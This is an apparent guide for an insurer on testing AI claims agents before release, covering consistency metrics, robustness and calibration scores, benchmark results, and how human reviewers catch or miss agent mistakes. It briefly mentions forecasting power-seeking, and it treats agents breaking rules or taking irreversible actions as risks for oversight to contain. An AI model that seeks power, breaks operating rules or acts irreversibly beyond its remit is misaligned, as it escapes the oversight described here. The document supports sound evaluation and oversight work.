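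Anthropic tested the forecasts on behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power, and found that they could predict what would emerge with up to about a thousand times as many prompts, a large improvement on counting failures. But someone has to name the behaviour in advance, and the larger set of prompts has to resemble the smaller one. Estimating a one-in-a-million probability also takes either millions of attempts or access to the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, which a vendor may not provide. The insurer could ask its vendor to run such a forecast for one or two specific disasters, such as the agent sending a customer's medical records to someone else.

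## Measuring consistency, robustness and confidence

Replaying old claims gives the insurer an error rate, but two agents with the same error rate can be very different to work with. Suppose two agents each handle 90% of claims correctly. One is erratic and has a 10% chance of a mistake on every claim. The other is consistent and always mishandles the same tenth of claims, for example those where two policies cover the same loss.

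Running each claim several times tells them apart. The usual measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent gets a randomly chosen case right in all of k runs. If p is the agent's success rate on one case, then

pass^k = average of pᵏ over all cases

Pass^8 is the chance that an agent gets the same claim right all eight times, averaged across claims. The erratic agent has a 0.9 chance of getting any claim right on each attempt, so its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The consistent agent always gets nine-tenths of claims right and always gets the rest wrong, so its pass^8 is 90%. On eight different claims, each agent has a 43% chance of making no mistakes.

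Both agents would make about 1,000 mistakes a month on 10,000 claims, but the insurer can do more about the consistent agent's mistakes. Once the insurer knows that they occur on claims with two policies, it can send those claims to a claims handler and let the agent decide the rest. The vendor can also reproduce the failure, which makes it easier to fix. With the erratic agent, handlers would have to check all 10,000 claims to find the mistakes, and two customers with identical claims might get different answers.

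If the insurer ran the erratic agent three times on each claim and took the majority decision, the error rate would fall from 10% to 2.8%, at three times the cost. Rerunning the consistent agent would not help, because it would get the same tenth of claims wrong each time. The consistent agent is easier to deploy only if someone can recognise those claims in advance.

Vendors may prefer to quote pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), an agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. An insurer would normally run an agent once on each customer's claim, so a best-of-ten figure is of little use to it.

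### Twelve measures

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University propose a much fuller set of measures in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries judge their systems, and found four recurring concerns. They turned these into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Measure | What it asks |
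|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Does the agent get the same result each time? |
| | Choice of actions | Does it use the same kinds of action? |
| | Order of actions | Does it take them in the same order? |
| | Resources | Are the cost and time similar? |
| Robustness | Faults | Does it still succeed when tools fail? |
| | Environment | Does it cope with changed field names and data formats? |
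| | Rewording | Does it cope with the same request in other words? |
| Predictability | Calibration | When it is 80% confident, is it right 80% of the time? |
| | Discrimination | Is it more confident when it is right? |
| | Brier score | How good is its confidence on both counts? |
| Safety | Compliance | How often does it keep to all the rules? |
| | Harm | How mild are its violations? |

Princeton's overall "reliability" score averages the first three dimensions. It leaves out accuracy, so it is not the probability that an agent handles a claim correctly.

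Outcome consistency uses the share of runs, p, in which the agent succeeds on a task:

outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. According to the project's website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an earlier version of the formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so the consistency figures in the preprint are too low.

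The score is easier to interpret as the chance that one run succeeds and another run on the same task fails. With n runs per task, this is

(1 − outcome consistency) / 2 × n / (n − 1)

A score of 0.83 from five runs therefore means that two runs differ about 11% of the time.

Robustness is a ratio, capped at 1:

robustness = success rate with the change / success rate without it

If an agent gets 90% of claims right as customers wrote them and 81% when someone rewords them, its robustness to rewording is 0.90 (81/90). If it gets 72% right when tools fail, its robustness to faults is 0.80 (72/90). A poor agent can still score high on this ratio. One that falls from 60% to 57% when claims are reworded scores 0.95, although it gets 43% of the reworded claims wrong.

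To measure calibration, the tester groups cases by how confident the agent was and compares its average confidence in each group with how often it was right:

calibration = 1 − the average gap, weighted by the size of each group

Suppose an agent is 95% confident on 60 claims and gets 54 of them right (90%). It is 70% confident on another 40 and gets 20 right (50%). The gaps are 5 and 20 percentage points, so its calibration is 1 − (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20), or 0.89.

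Discrimination is the share of success-failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. If the agent was 95%, 90% and 70% confident on three claims it got right, and 80% and 60% confident on two it got wrong, it ranks five of the six pairs correctly and scores 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

An agent's confidence should match its accuracy overall and be lower on the claims it gets wrong. An agent that is right 90% of the time could say "90% confident" about every claim and be perfectly calibrated, but this would not help anyone find its mistakes. The Brier score, 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), penalises both faults. For a single claim made with 95% confidence, the penalty is about 0.90 if the claim is wrong and 0.0025 if it is right.

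### What the Princeton tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of general research tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. The 26 came from a set of 50 about airline bookings and refunds, and the researchers left out the 24 in which others had found errors. Errors in an answer key distort measures of confidence as well as accuracy, because an agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident if the key marks it wrong.

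Each agent attempted every task five times. Further runs tested each agent with five rewordings of each task, with changed data formats, and with a 20% chance of a fault on each tool call. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the records for broken rules.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while the overall reliability score improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, possibly because GAIA's open-ended tasks offer more ways to go wrong. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order.

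Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stagnated and was worse in some of the newest models. Recent models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, which is close to the mistake an insurer would worry about most.

Princeton's results pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* allow a closer comparison of two OpenAI models released about four months apart:

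| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to faults | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Compliance | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The newer model was right far more often and was better at assessing its own work, but it was hardly more consistent and no better at following the rules. With only 26 tasks, the small differences could easily be due to chance. The results also depend on the kind of work. GPT-5.5 averages 0.84 across the consistency measures on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model.

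The near-perfect scores for faults partly reflect a mild test. In Rabanser and colleagues' published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of success. Only about a tenth of faults get through (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so with a 20% fault rate, the agent sees a fault on about 2% of calls. Nine in ten of the faults are obvious errors, such as a timeout. Few return incomplete or empty data, which an agent might mistake for a real answer. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they covered only some of the disruptions agents meet in practice.

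### Newer models

In late November 2026, the tracker still listed the same 15 models. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so it had no results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Other researchers have run newer models repeatedly on the same tasks, but they haven't used Princeton's full set of measures.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant study for the insurer. It simulated 507 business tasks, 100 of them in car insurance, and ran each model 20 times on every task. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58% of runs and Kimi K3 in 57%, so they are a real example of the two agents with equal success rates. Astra solved 231 tasks every time, failed 147 every time, and had mixed results on the other 129. Kimi solved 68 every time, failed 31 every time, and had mixed results on the other 408.

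Astra was less consistent at other work. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran models eight times on auditing tasks, and *BizAgentBench* (2026) reports results for three runs of long business tasks.

| Test | Model | Success in one run | Success in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Ko and colleagues, 20 runs | Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 48% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 58% | 46% |
| | Kimi K3 | 57% | 13% |
| *FinancialAuditBench*, 8 runs | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
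| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 31% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |
| *BizAgentBench*, 3 runs | GPT-6 Sol | 61% | 40% |

(Li, Ko and colleagues report 17.6% for Kimi because their formula gives partial credit for tasks it solved in most runs.)

On the auditing tasks, even the older GLM-5.2 model beat Astra over eight runs, scoring 16%, though it succeeded in only 29% of single runs. On software security repairs, however, Astra was again the steadier model. *CWE-bench* (2026) gave each agent four attempts at each of 250 tasks, and Astra had mixed results on 44 of them, compared with 66 for Claude Opus 5.5. Consistency therefore seems to depend on the kind of work as well as the model, so an insurer can't assume that a model that was consistent on one kind of task will be consistent on another.

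These agents are still far from completely erratic. If Opus 5.5 had failed at random, its 69% success rate would have given a pass^8 of only 5%, but it achieved 44%. Many of its failures recur on the same tasks, so an insurer has some hope of finding the pattern.

A newer model will probably make fewer mistakes, and its confidence may be better calibrated, so the vendor is partly right to expect reliability to come with the next model. But the evidence gives little reason to expect that the remaining mistakes will be confined to the same claims, or that the model's confidence will distinguish them from its correct answers. The insurer would have to measure both again for each new version.

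### Would a good enough model make this unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues argue for measuring reliability separately from accuracy because two models with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. They accept that separate measures would be redundant for a perfect model. A model that is always right is also consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always claiming certainty. But current models are well short of perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder ones.

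The objection does get stronger as accuracy rises. An agent with accuracy a has a long-run outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². At 94% accuracy, consistency could be anywhere from 0.77 to 1, so it is well worth measuring. At 99%, it must be at least 0.96, so the insurer would learn little from measuring it.

There is no such limit for robustness. An agent could get 99% of the test claims right and still do badly when customers word their requests differently or the date format in the policy database changes. High accuracy on one set of cases is a poor reason to skip the rewording and fault tests.

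### How many runs

Repeating the same claims can't replace testing on more claims. If the insurer runs 400 claims five times each, it has 2,000 results, but for the consistent agent the four extra runs of each claim add no information about its error rate. The insurer should calculate the error rate in its release standard from one run per claim, chosen in advance, and use the repeats only to measure consistency.

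Five runs are a reasonable start. If the agent gets a claim wrong half the time, it has only a 3% chance of getting it right in all five. If it gets the claim wrong one time in ten, that chance is 59%, which falls to 12% with 20 runs. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft framework for testing agents at banks and similar firms, suggests extra runs where results vary or mistakes cost more. The insurer could run 100 randomly chosen claims five times each, then continue to 20 runs for large payments and for claims with mixed results. It should still calculate the consistency score from the first five runs, since many of the claims given extra runs were chosen for their inconsistency.

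The runs should be independent and use the settings the insurer plans to use in practice. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of banking agents, notes that pass^k predicts results on fresh attempts only if the attempts are independent and the configuration is fixed. An agent that keeps notes would therefore have to start each run without notes from earlier runs. Princeton set the models' temperature, which controls how much their output varies, to zero where it could. It warns that this may overstate the consistency of agents that need a higher temperature to do well.

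### Which changes to inject

For the rewording test, the insurer could write five versions of each customer's message, including some with typing errors, abbreviations and unfinished sentences. A language model can draft them, but a claims handler should check that each one still describes the same claim, because "water came in" may not mean the same as "a pipe burst" under the policy. Rewording can also make a task easier. In one of Princeton's published examples, the agent has to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is, but one rewording names Paris, which the agent was supposed to work out.

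An inconsistent agent sometimes changes its decision on identical messages, so if a decision changes after rewording, the wording may not be the cause. The insurer should compare how often rewording a message changes the decision with how often repeating it unchanged does. It can test changes to data the same way, by renaming fields or writing dates in another format.

To simulate faults, the insurer can make its copies of the tools time out, refuse requests or return half a policy document. Unlike in Princeton's test, the agent should see faults at the rate the insurer intends, after any automatic retries the live system would make.

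A payment system also needs a test in which the payment goes through but the confirmation never arrives. The agent may pay the customer twice if it tries again, but if it always assumes the payment succeeded, it may miss one that failed. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, created faults like this around recorded agent actions in a test system. In 200 pairs of trials with either a crash after the action or a repeated request, each of three simpler set-ups repeated the action 117 times. The full set-up never repeated it, using a permanent record of each action, an identifier that let the receiving system reject duplicates, and a check with that system after a crash.

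When Xu switched off the post-crash check and relied on rejecting duplicates, no action happened twice. But in all 100 known cases where the system crashed just after acting, it could not determine whether the action had happened. The full set-up handled actions at about a seventh of the rate of the simplest one, which probably matters little to an insurer making a few hundred payments a day. Xu used a simulated target, so the insurer would need to repeat the test with a copy of its own payment software.

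Faults and odd wording can also occur together. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) runs each task twice under every combination of two fault rates and three levels of rewording, for a total of 12 runs per task. The insurer might do this for a few dozen important claims.

Whoever marks these runs should check the final records as well as the agent's messages. Li, Ko and colleagues examined almost 80,000 failed runs and found that in 67% of them the agent had changed some data, finished normally and received no error from its last tool call. Updating the wrong record or entering the wrong value accounted for 30% of failures in car insurance, compared with 4% to 11% in the other four kinds of work they studied.

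The whole programme costs $9,000, less than half of the $22,000 a month that the insurer expects to gain from an agent with a 6% error rate and no severe failures. It takes 1,800 runs at $5 each: 400 claims run once, 100 of them run four more times, and those 100 run once in each of five rewordings and once with each of five sets of faults.

### Which results should block release

Like IMDA, Hsu and colleagues recommend setting minimum results in advance and failing any agent that misses a safety minimum. They also keep the measures separate instead of combining them into one score.

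The insurer's release standard allows no severe failures in the test, and a severe failure should count even if it happens in only one run out of 20 or only during a fault. A duplicate payment after a lost confirmation should also block release. The limit of 8% wrong decisions should apply to reworded claims too, because customers will word their claims in ways the test set does not contain. Applying this limit is better than requiring a minimum robustness ratio, which a poor agent could meet.

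Whether low consistency should block release depends on how much the agent does alone. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a person who reviews an agent's suggestions can make up for some inconsistency, but nobody catches the mistakes of an agent acting alone. An insurer that lets the agent refuse claims by itself might require, for example, that two runs on the same claim reach different decisions at most 5% of the time. The insurer needs to set minimum scores for calibration and discrimination only if it plans to use the agent's confidence to decide which claims go to a person. Differences in cost or in the order of steps are usually worth recording but seldom a reason to block release, unless the insurer requires a particular order.

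A combined safety score can hide severe violations, which is why the release standard treats them separately. Princeton combines its two safety measures as

safety = 1 − share of cases with a violation × average severity

where a minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a severe one 1. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of τ-bench cases, with an average severity of 0.6, so its safety score was 0.96. An average above 0.5 is possible only if at least one violation was severe. An agent that committed a minor violation in 15% of cases, and never anything worse, would also score 0.96.

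Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score for this reason and treat any decline in safety as a separate, hard constraint. The insurer should go further and count severe violations individually, because an agent that sends $20,000 to a stranger once in 2,000 claims would have a safety score of 0.9995 if it broke no other rules.

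## Testing the system together with its human reviewers

The insurer's limit of 8% wrong decisions applies to the decisions customers receive, so if claims handlers check some of the agent's decisions first, the insurer has to test the agent and its reviewers together. An agent that is right on 80% of claims can meet the limit only if the insurer finds enough of the wrong decisions and the reviewers correct them.

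Suppose such an agent handles 1,000 claims and states its confidence in each decision. The insurer accepts the 700 most confident decisions without review and sends the other 300 to claims handlers. If 96% of the accepted decisions are right, and the handlers reach the right decision on 98% of theirs, customers receive 672 + 294 = 966 correct decisions, or 96.6%. In general,

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

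R is the reliability of the agent and its reviewers together, c is the share of claims accepted without review, a is the accuracy of those accepted claims, and h is the share of reviewed claims that end with the right decision.

The agent's confidence predicts its mistakes very well in this example, because 172 of its 200 mistakes are among the 300 claims that go to review. If its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, only 80% of the accepted claims would be right, and the same amount of review would give 85.4% reliability. In that case, the insurer would have to review about 83% of claims to reach 95% reliability.

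An oversight policy is the rule that decides which results go to a person. Here it is a confidence threshold, but it could also send every refusal or every flood claim to a handler. The policy largely determines whether the agent is worth using. If the agent saves $3 a claim before review and each review costs $6, reviewing 30% of claims costs an average of $1.80 a claim and leaves a saving of $1.20. Reviewing half of them would use up the whole saving.

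### Choosing a policy and testing it

*READY or Not*, which Scale AI published in September 2026, sets out a procedure for choosing an oversight policy. Scale AI sells evaluation services, so it benefits if companies decide they need this kind of test, but a buyer can easily check the arithmetic.

The tester runs the agent on a representative set of cases and records each result, whether it was right, and the agent's confidence. Using half the cases, the tester calculates the reliability and cost of each possible confidence threshold and picks the cheapest one that meets the target. The tester then applies that threshold, unchanged, to the other half. If it misses the target there, the tester must use new cases to test any adjusted threshold.

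The held-out half matters because a threshold chosen with hindsight looks better than it is. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, ran AI tools on six kinds of document work from regulated finance and calculated how much of the output a person would have to check to keep errors within 1%. For tools that cited their sources and stated their confidence, the share was 40% when the threshold was chosen with the errors already known, and 49% on new cases. Even then, 3 of 20 set-ups exceeded the error limit. If a tool stated no confidence, a person had to check everything. Having the tool check its own work cut the figure to 44%, but it took nearly twice as long and 4 of 20 set-ups exceeded the limit. This is one independent researcher's work on a small set of tasks, so the exact percentages may not carry over to insurance.

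*READY or Not* also requires the lower confidence bound, not just the estimate, to reach the target, because a system whose true reliability was exactly 95% would score above 95% in about half of all tests. In the insurer's example, 672 correct decisions out of 700 give a lower bound of about 94.6% for the accepted claims. Combining this with 98% for the reviewed claims gives an overall bound of 95.6%, which meets a 95% target. If the insurer had tested only 250 claims and got the same percentages, the estimate would still be 96.6%, but the bound would be 94.2% and the system would fail.

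The same calculation gives the minimum accuracy the reviewers need. To meet a 95% target on the estimate alone, they must get at least 278 of the 300 claims right, or 92.7%. After allowing for sampling error in the accepted claims, they need about 96%. The procedure reports this minimum for each system, so a buyer can compare it with its own reviewers' accuracy.

Everything above assumes a success rate for the reviewers. If the insurer can afford it, a better test is to have handlers review the 300 claims and then mark all 1,000 final decisions. If 966 are right, the lower bound is about 95.5%, without any assumptions about the reviewers.

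### The clinical-audit study

The researchers tried their procedure on 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the agent searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It could answer yes or no, or report that data were missing or that the case was medically ambiguous. The researchers chose each system's threshold on 375 cases, aiming five percentage points above the target to allow for luck, and tested it on the other 375. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of the policies chosen this way passed, compared with 46% without the margin.

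GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost tied when working alone, with 72.8% and 72.5% of answers right. To pass at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones (a discrimination score of 0.68 against 0.60). For an insurer with 10,000 claims a month and reviews at $6 each, a difference in review rates that large would save about $5,800 a month.

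However, no clinician reviewed any of these cases. The researchers assumed that review would produce the right answer 90% of the time, and then repeated the calculation with other values:

| Assumed success of review | Share reviewed, GPT-5.4 | Share reviewed, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

The two systems are nearly level again with perfect reviewers, but the choice of agent matters far more when reviewers are weaker. The researchers also used the same success rate for every reviewed case, although an agent's least confident cases are probably harder for people too.

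Some of the gap may come from where the thresholds fell. A threshold can only separate confidence values that the agent uses, so some systems have few possible thresholds. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were both right 66.4% of the time without human review. Qwen needed a review rate of 61.9% and MiniMax only 33.9%, even though Qwen's confidence was more informative. Qwen's nearest usable threshold gave an estimated reliability of 87.4%, well above the target.

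Fifteen of the 16 systems passed at 76%. GLM-5.2 failed, with an estimate of 76.2% and a lower bound of 72.5%. Only 10.9% of its cases went to review, too few for better reviewers to have made it pass. A stricter threshold would have worked, but would have sent 32% of cases to review, compared with 22.4% for Claude Opus 5. Gemini-3.1-Pro passed only by sending every case to a person, so it decided none by itself. It used only five different confidence values.

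A target of 76% is low. It allows nearly one audit in four to be wrong, and the best three agents got 75.7% on the first half of the cases without review. It is also well below the 90% accuracy that the researchers assumed for the reviewers. At a target of 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of cases, and the reviewers' assumed accuracy made any target above 90% impossible to reach. The insurer's 8% limit amounts to a target of 92%, so none of the 16 systems would have met it under this assumption.

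How much review is needed also depends on what counts as success. When the researchers counted an answer as right only if the agent had reached it without a serious procedural flaw, the share of cases going to review, averaged across all the targets, rose from 53% to 70%.

A cruder oversight policy did about as well as the confidence threshold. It sent every "data missing" or "ambiguous" answer to a person, along with any low-confidence yes or no answer. This policy needed slightly less review on average (48.9% against 53.0%) because those answers were wrong more often, though the researchers had expected it to waste reviewers' time. An insurer should probably try similar policies, such as reviewing all refusals plus any other low-confidence decision.

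### How many mistakes reviewers catch

In the insurer's example, the agent has already decided 128 of the 300 claims sent for review correctly, so handlers who approved everything would have a success rate of 43%. To reach 98%, they have to correct 166 of the 172 mistakes, or 97%, without overturning any correct decisions. To meet the 95% target on the estimate alone, they have to correct 150, or 87%.

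People often catch far fewer errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Four of the seven scored figures contained planted errors, about the same proportion as in the insurer's review queue. Participants caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits and 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong table cell, but only 31% of those that they could recognise only by understanding the rules for which figures counted. Similarly, an insurer's handlers might notice a mistyped amount but miss a payment that the policy did not cover.

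Mistakes are also hard to catch when everything else looks fine. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with basic to advanced programming skills work with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect, and participants had been warned that passing those checks did not guarantee correct code. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. An insurer therefore can't rely on reviewers to report when their checking is inadequate.

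Expert reviewers also miss mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and caught 44% of the planted errors, but they also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught larger errors more often. After disagreeing with the AI, they rarely changed their own ratings, so noticing a problem did not reliably lead to a correction.

A wrong suggestion can even make an expert do worse than they would alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which helped to build trust. The insurer therefore shouldn't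 assume that its handlers will be as accurate when reviewing the AI's suggestions as they are on ordinary claims.

Other results are more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of speech technology for clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians presumably did well because they knew what the notes were supposed to say, an advantage that a handler seeing a claim for the first time does not have. The paper also warns that omissions are hard to spot.

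The table applies these catch rates to the insurer's 1,000 claims. It includes the best result from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study in which people checked a web-browsing agent's answers. The table's figures are for reviewers who correct every mistake they notice and leave correct decisions alone, so real results could be worse.

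| Who checked what | Mistakes caught | Success rate of review (h) | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, speech-recognition notes | 88% | 93% | 95.1% |
| Online workers, wrong digits | 82% | 90% | 94.1% |
| Technology staff, a web agent's answers | 65% | 80% | 91.2% |
| Experts, ratings of teaching videos | 44% | 68% | 87.6% |
| Programmers, hidden defects in code | 39% | 65% | 86.8% |
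| Online workers, errors of rule knowledge | 31% | 60% | 85.3% |

Only the first two rows meet the insurer's 92% target, and only the first reaches 95%, before any allowance for sampling error.

Checking court papers in debt cases may be the nearest match to claims work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that an AI assistant that cited its evidence raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, and cut review time by 24% to 34%. A success rate of 94% would give about 95% in the insurer's example. But the 94% covers all the judgements in the study, while the insurer's handlers would mainly see claims where the agent's confidence was lowest.

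Laboratory studies may make reviewers look worse than they are at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies in which people relied too much on AI advice and four in which they did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own jobs, and the studies that did find over-reliance among such experts found it to be much weaker. The radiologists are a clear exception. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI systems in real settings.

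The insurer can test its own reviewers by mixing deliberately wrong decisions into their normal review queue. The errors should match the kinds the agent made in replay, in roughly the same proportions. The insurer should count an error as caught only if the final decision is right, and should also count the correct decisions that reviewers changed for the worse. It has to do this before any of those decisions reach customers.

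Improving the reviewers' work may help as much as improving the AI. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a system that flags errors in American food-benefit payments for people to correct. Twenty-one jurisdictions met their error target when reviewers corrected every real error the AI flagged, and 17 did when reviewers corrected 60% of them. Lowering the share of detectable errors that the AI flagged from 100% to 60% had the same effect. More jurisdictions met the target when people also reviewed some unflagged cases, which suggests that the insurer should check a sample of the decisions it would otherwise accept.

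### Workload, trust and feedback

Reviewers with less time tend to check less. In *PaperTrail* (2026), people answered questions about research papers with an AI system that showed its evidence. More than half said the time limit of about twenty minutes kept them from using this evidence properly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the defect rather than checking.

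Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a simple model of the effect. If a mistake takes k minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/k)

Suppose k is five minutes, as in Lijo's example. A handler who spends five minutes on a claim then catches 63% of mistakes, and one who spends ten minutes catches 86%. Meeting the 95% target requires catching 87%, which takes a little over ten minutes per claim. At 10,000 claims a month with 30% going to review, that is about 514 hours, or just over three full-time staff. If a storm doubled the number of claims, the same staff would have about five minutes for each review. They would catch about 64% of the mistakes, and overall reliability would fall to 91%. The curve is an assumption, but an insurer could replace it with its own measurements by testing reviewers at normal and peak workloads.

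Trust has a similar effect, because people who expect few mistakes have less reason to look for them. Lijo tested this with an AI model as the reviewer, so his result is only indirect evidence about people. When he told the reviewer that drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it had the true rate. It also let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. Beck and colleagues found that people with a favourable view of AI missed more errors. But they found no clear difference in how carefully people checked later suggestions when the first three were all correct rather than all wrong.

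In that experiment, a bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants had no meaningful effect, though the bonus was small. When participants had to supply the correct figure for every suggestion they rejected, they rejected fewer suggestions and accepted more wrong ones. The insurer's handlers may likewise approve more of the agent's mistakes if they have to fill in a long form to reject a decision.

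Better displays seem to help reviewers save time more than catch mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster than the original display, but their accuracy hardly improved, and they were more confident when they wrongly accepted an answer. Many who accepted wrong answers said the agent's process had looked reasonable. Each of these studies had only 12 participants, so a modest gain in accuracy could have gone unnoticed. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) likewise found that tools for checking AI answers against documents saved time without reducing overall accuracy.

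Feedback may be more useful. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, although practice probably explains some of the gain. Seeing the agent fail may also help, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when they had just seen the agent's code fail, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. The insurer could regularly show handlers the planted mistakes they had missed.

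Reviewers could also decide before they see the agent's answer. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people made their own identification first and then received AI advice. Members of the general public switched to a wrong recommendation 9.0% of the time, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so 3.9% of the time. Deciding first would take the insurer's reviewers about as long as handling the claim without the agent, so it makes sense mainly for large payments.

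### Review during the task

People can review an agent's work after it finishes, but they can also step in while it works, for example to correct its plan or approve an action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that this oversight is necessary because agents can take actions that are hard or impossible to reverse, and because people who see only the output can't reliably catch every error.

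An agent is much harder to test when a handler can step in partway through its work than when review comes at the end. With review at the end, the threshold does not affect what the agent did, so the insurer can run 400 claims once and use the saved results to compare any number of thresholds. But when a handler steps in halfway, everything after that point may change, and a saved run doesn't show how. Comparing 20 approval rules on 400 claims would take up to 8,000 new runs, each involving a person or a realistic simulation of one. Cost is also harder to predict, because an interruption can lengthen or shorten the agent's work.

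*READY or Not* covers review during the task in its mathematics but tests only review at the end. There is little evidence from elsewhere. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that nearly all the oversight experiments it draws on predate long-running agents, and that researchers have rarely tested whether the findings apply to them.

An AI system can still produce wrong results when people are able to step in. In another of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, 12 people used an agent that let them edit its plan, take over the browser and approve important actions. Of the 31 attempts that finished without technical problems or running out of time, 16 ended with a wrong result. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts were wrong.

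An insurer can avoid much of this difficulty by making the irreversible step the last one. The agent prepares the whole decision, including the payment, but ordinary software holds the money until the oversight policy accepts the decision or sends it to a handler. The insurer can then test that policy on saved runs. It would need to test mid-task review only for actions that can't wait until the end, such as sending a customer's medical records to an outside expert.

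## Silent trials, staged rollout and re-testing

An agent and its reviewers may do well on old claims but struggle with the claims arriving today. The insurer can test for this without risk to customers by running a silent trial. In a silent trial, the agent works on live claims and the insurer stores its output, but claims handlers never see the output and nobody acts on it.

### How a silent trial works

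Hospitals have the most experience with silent trials. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman et al., 2022) describes a test of a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which children have an obstruction that needs surgery. From August to December 2020, doctors at a Toronto children's hospital treated patients as usual, while a separate research team ran the model on the same patients' images without showing the doctors its predictions. The team later looked up which kidneys had been operated on and counted those as obstructed.

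On the original test data, the model's discrimination was 0.90, meaning it gave the higher score to the obstructed kidney in 90% of pairs. In the silent trial, discrimination was 0.50, no better than guessing, and the model flagged all 523 kidneys.

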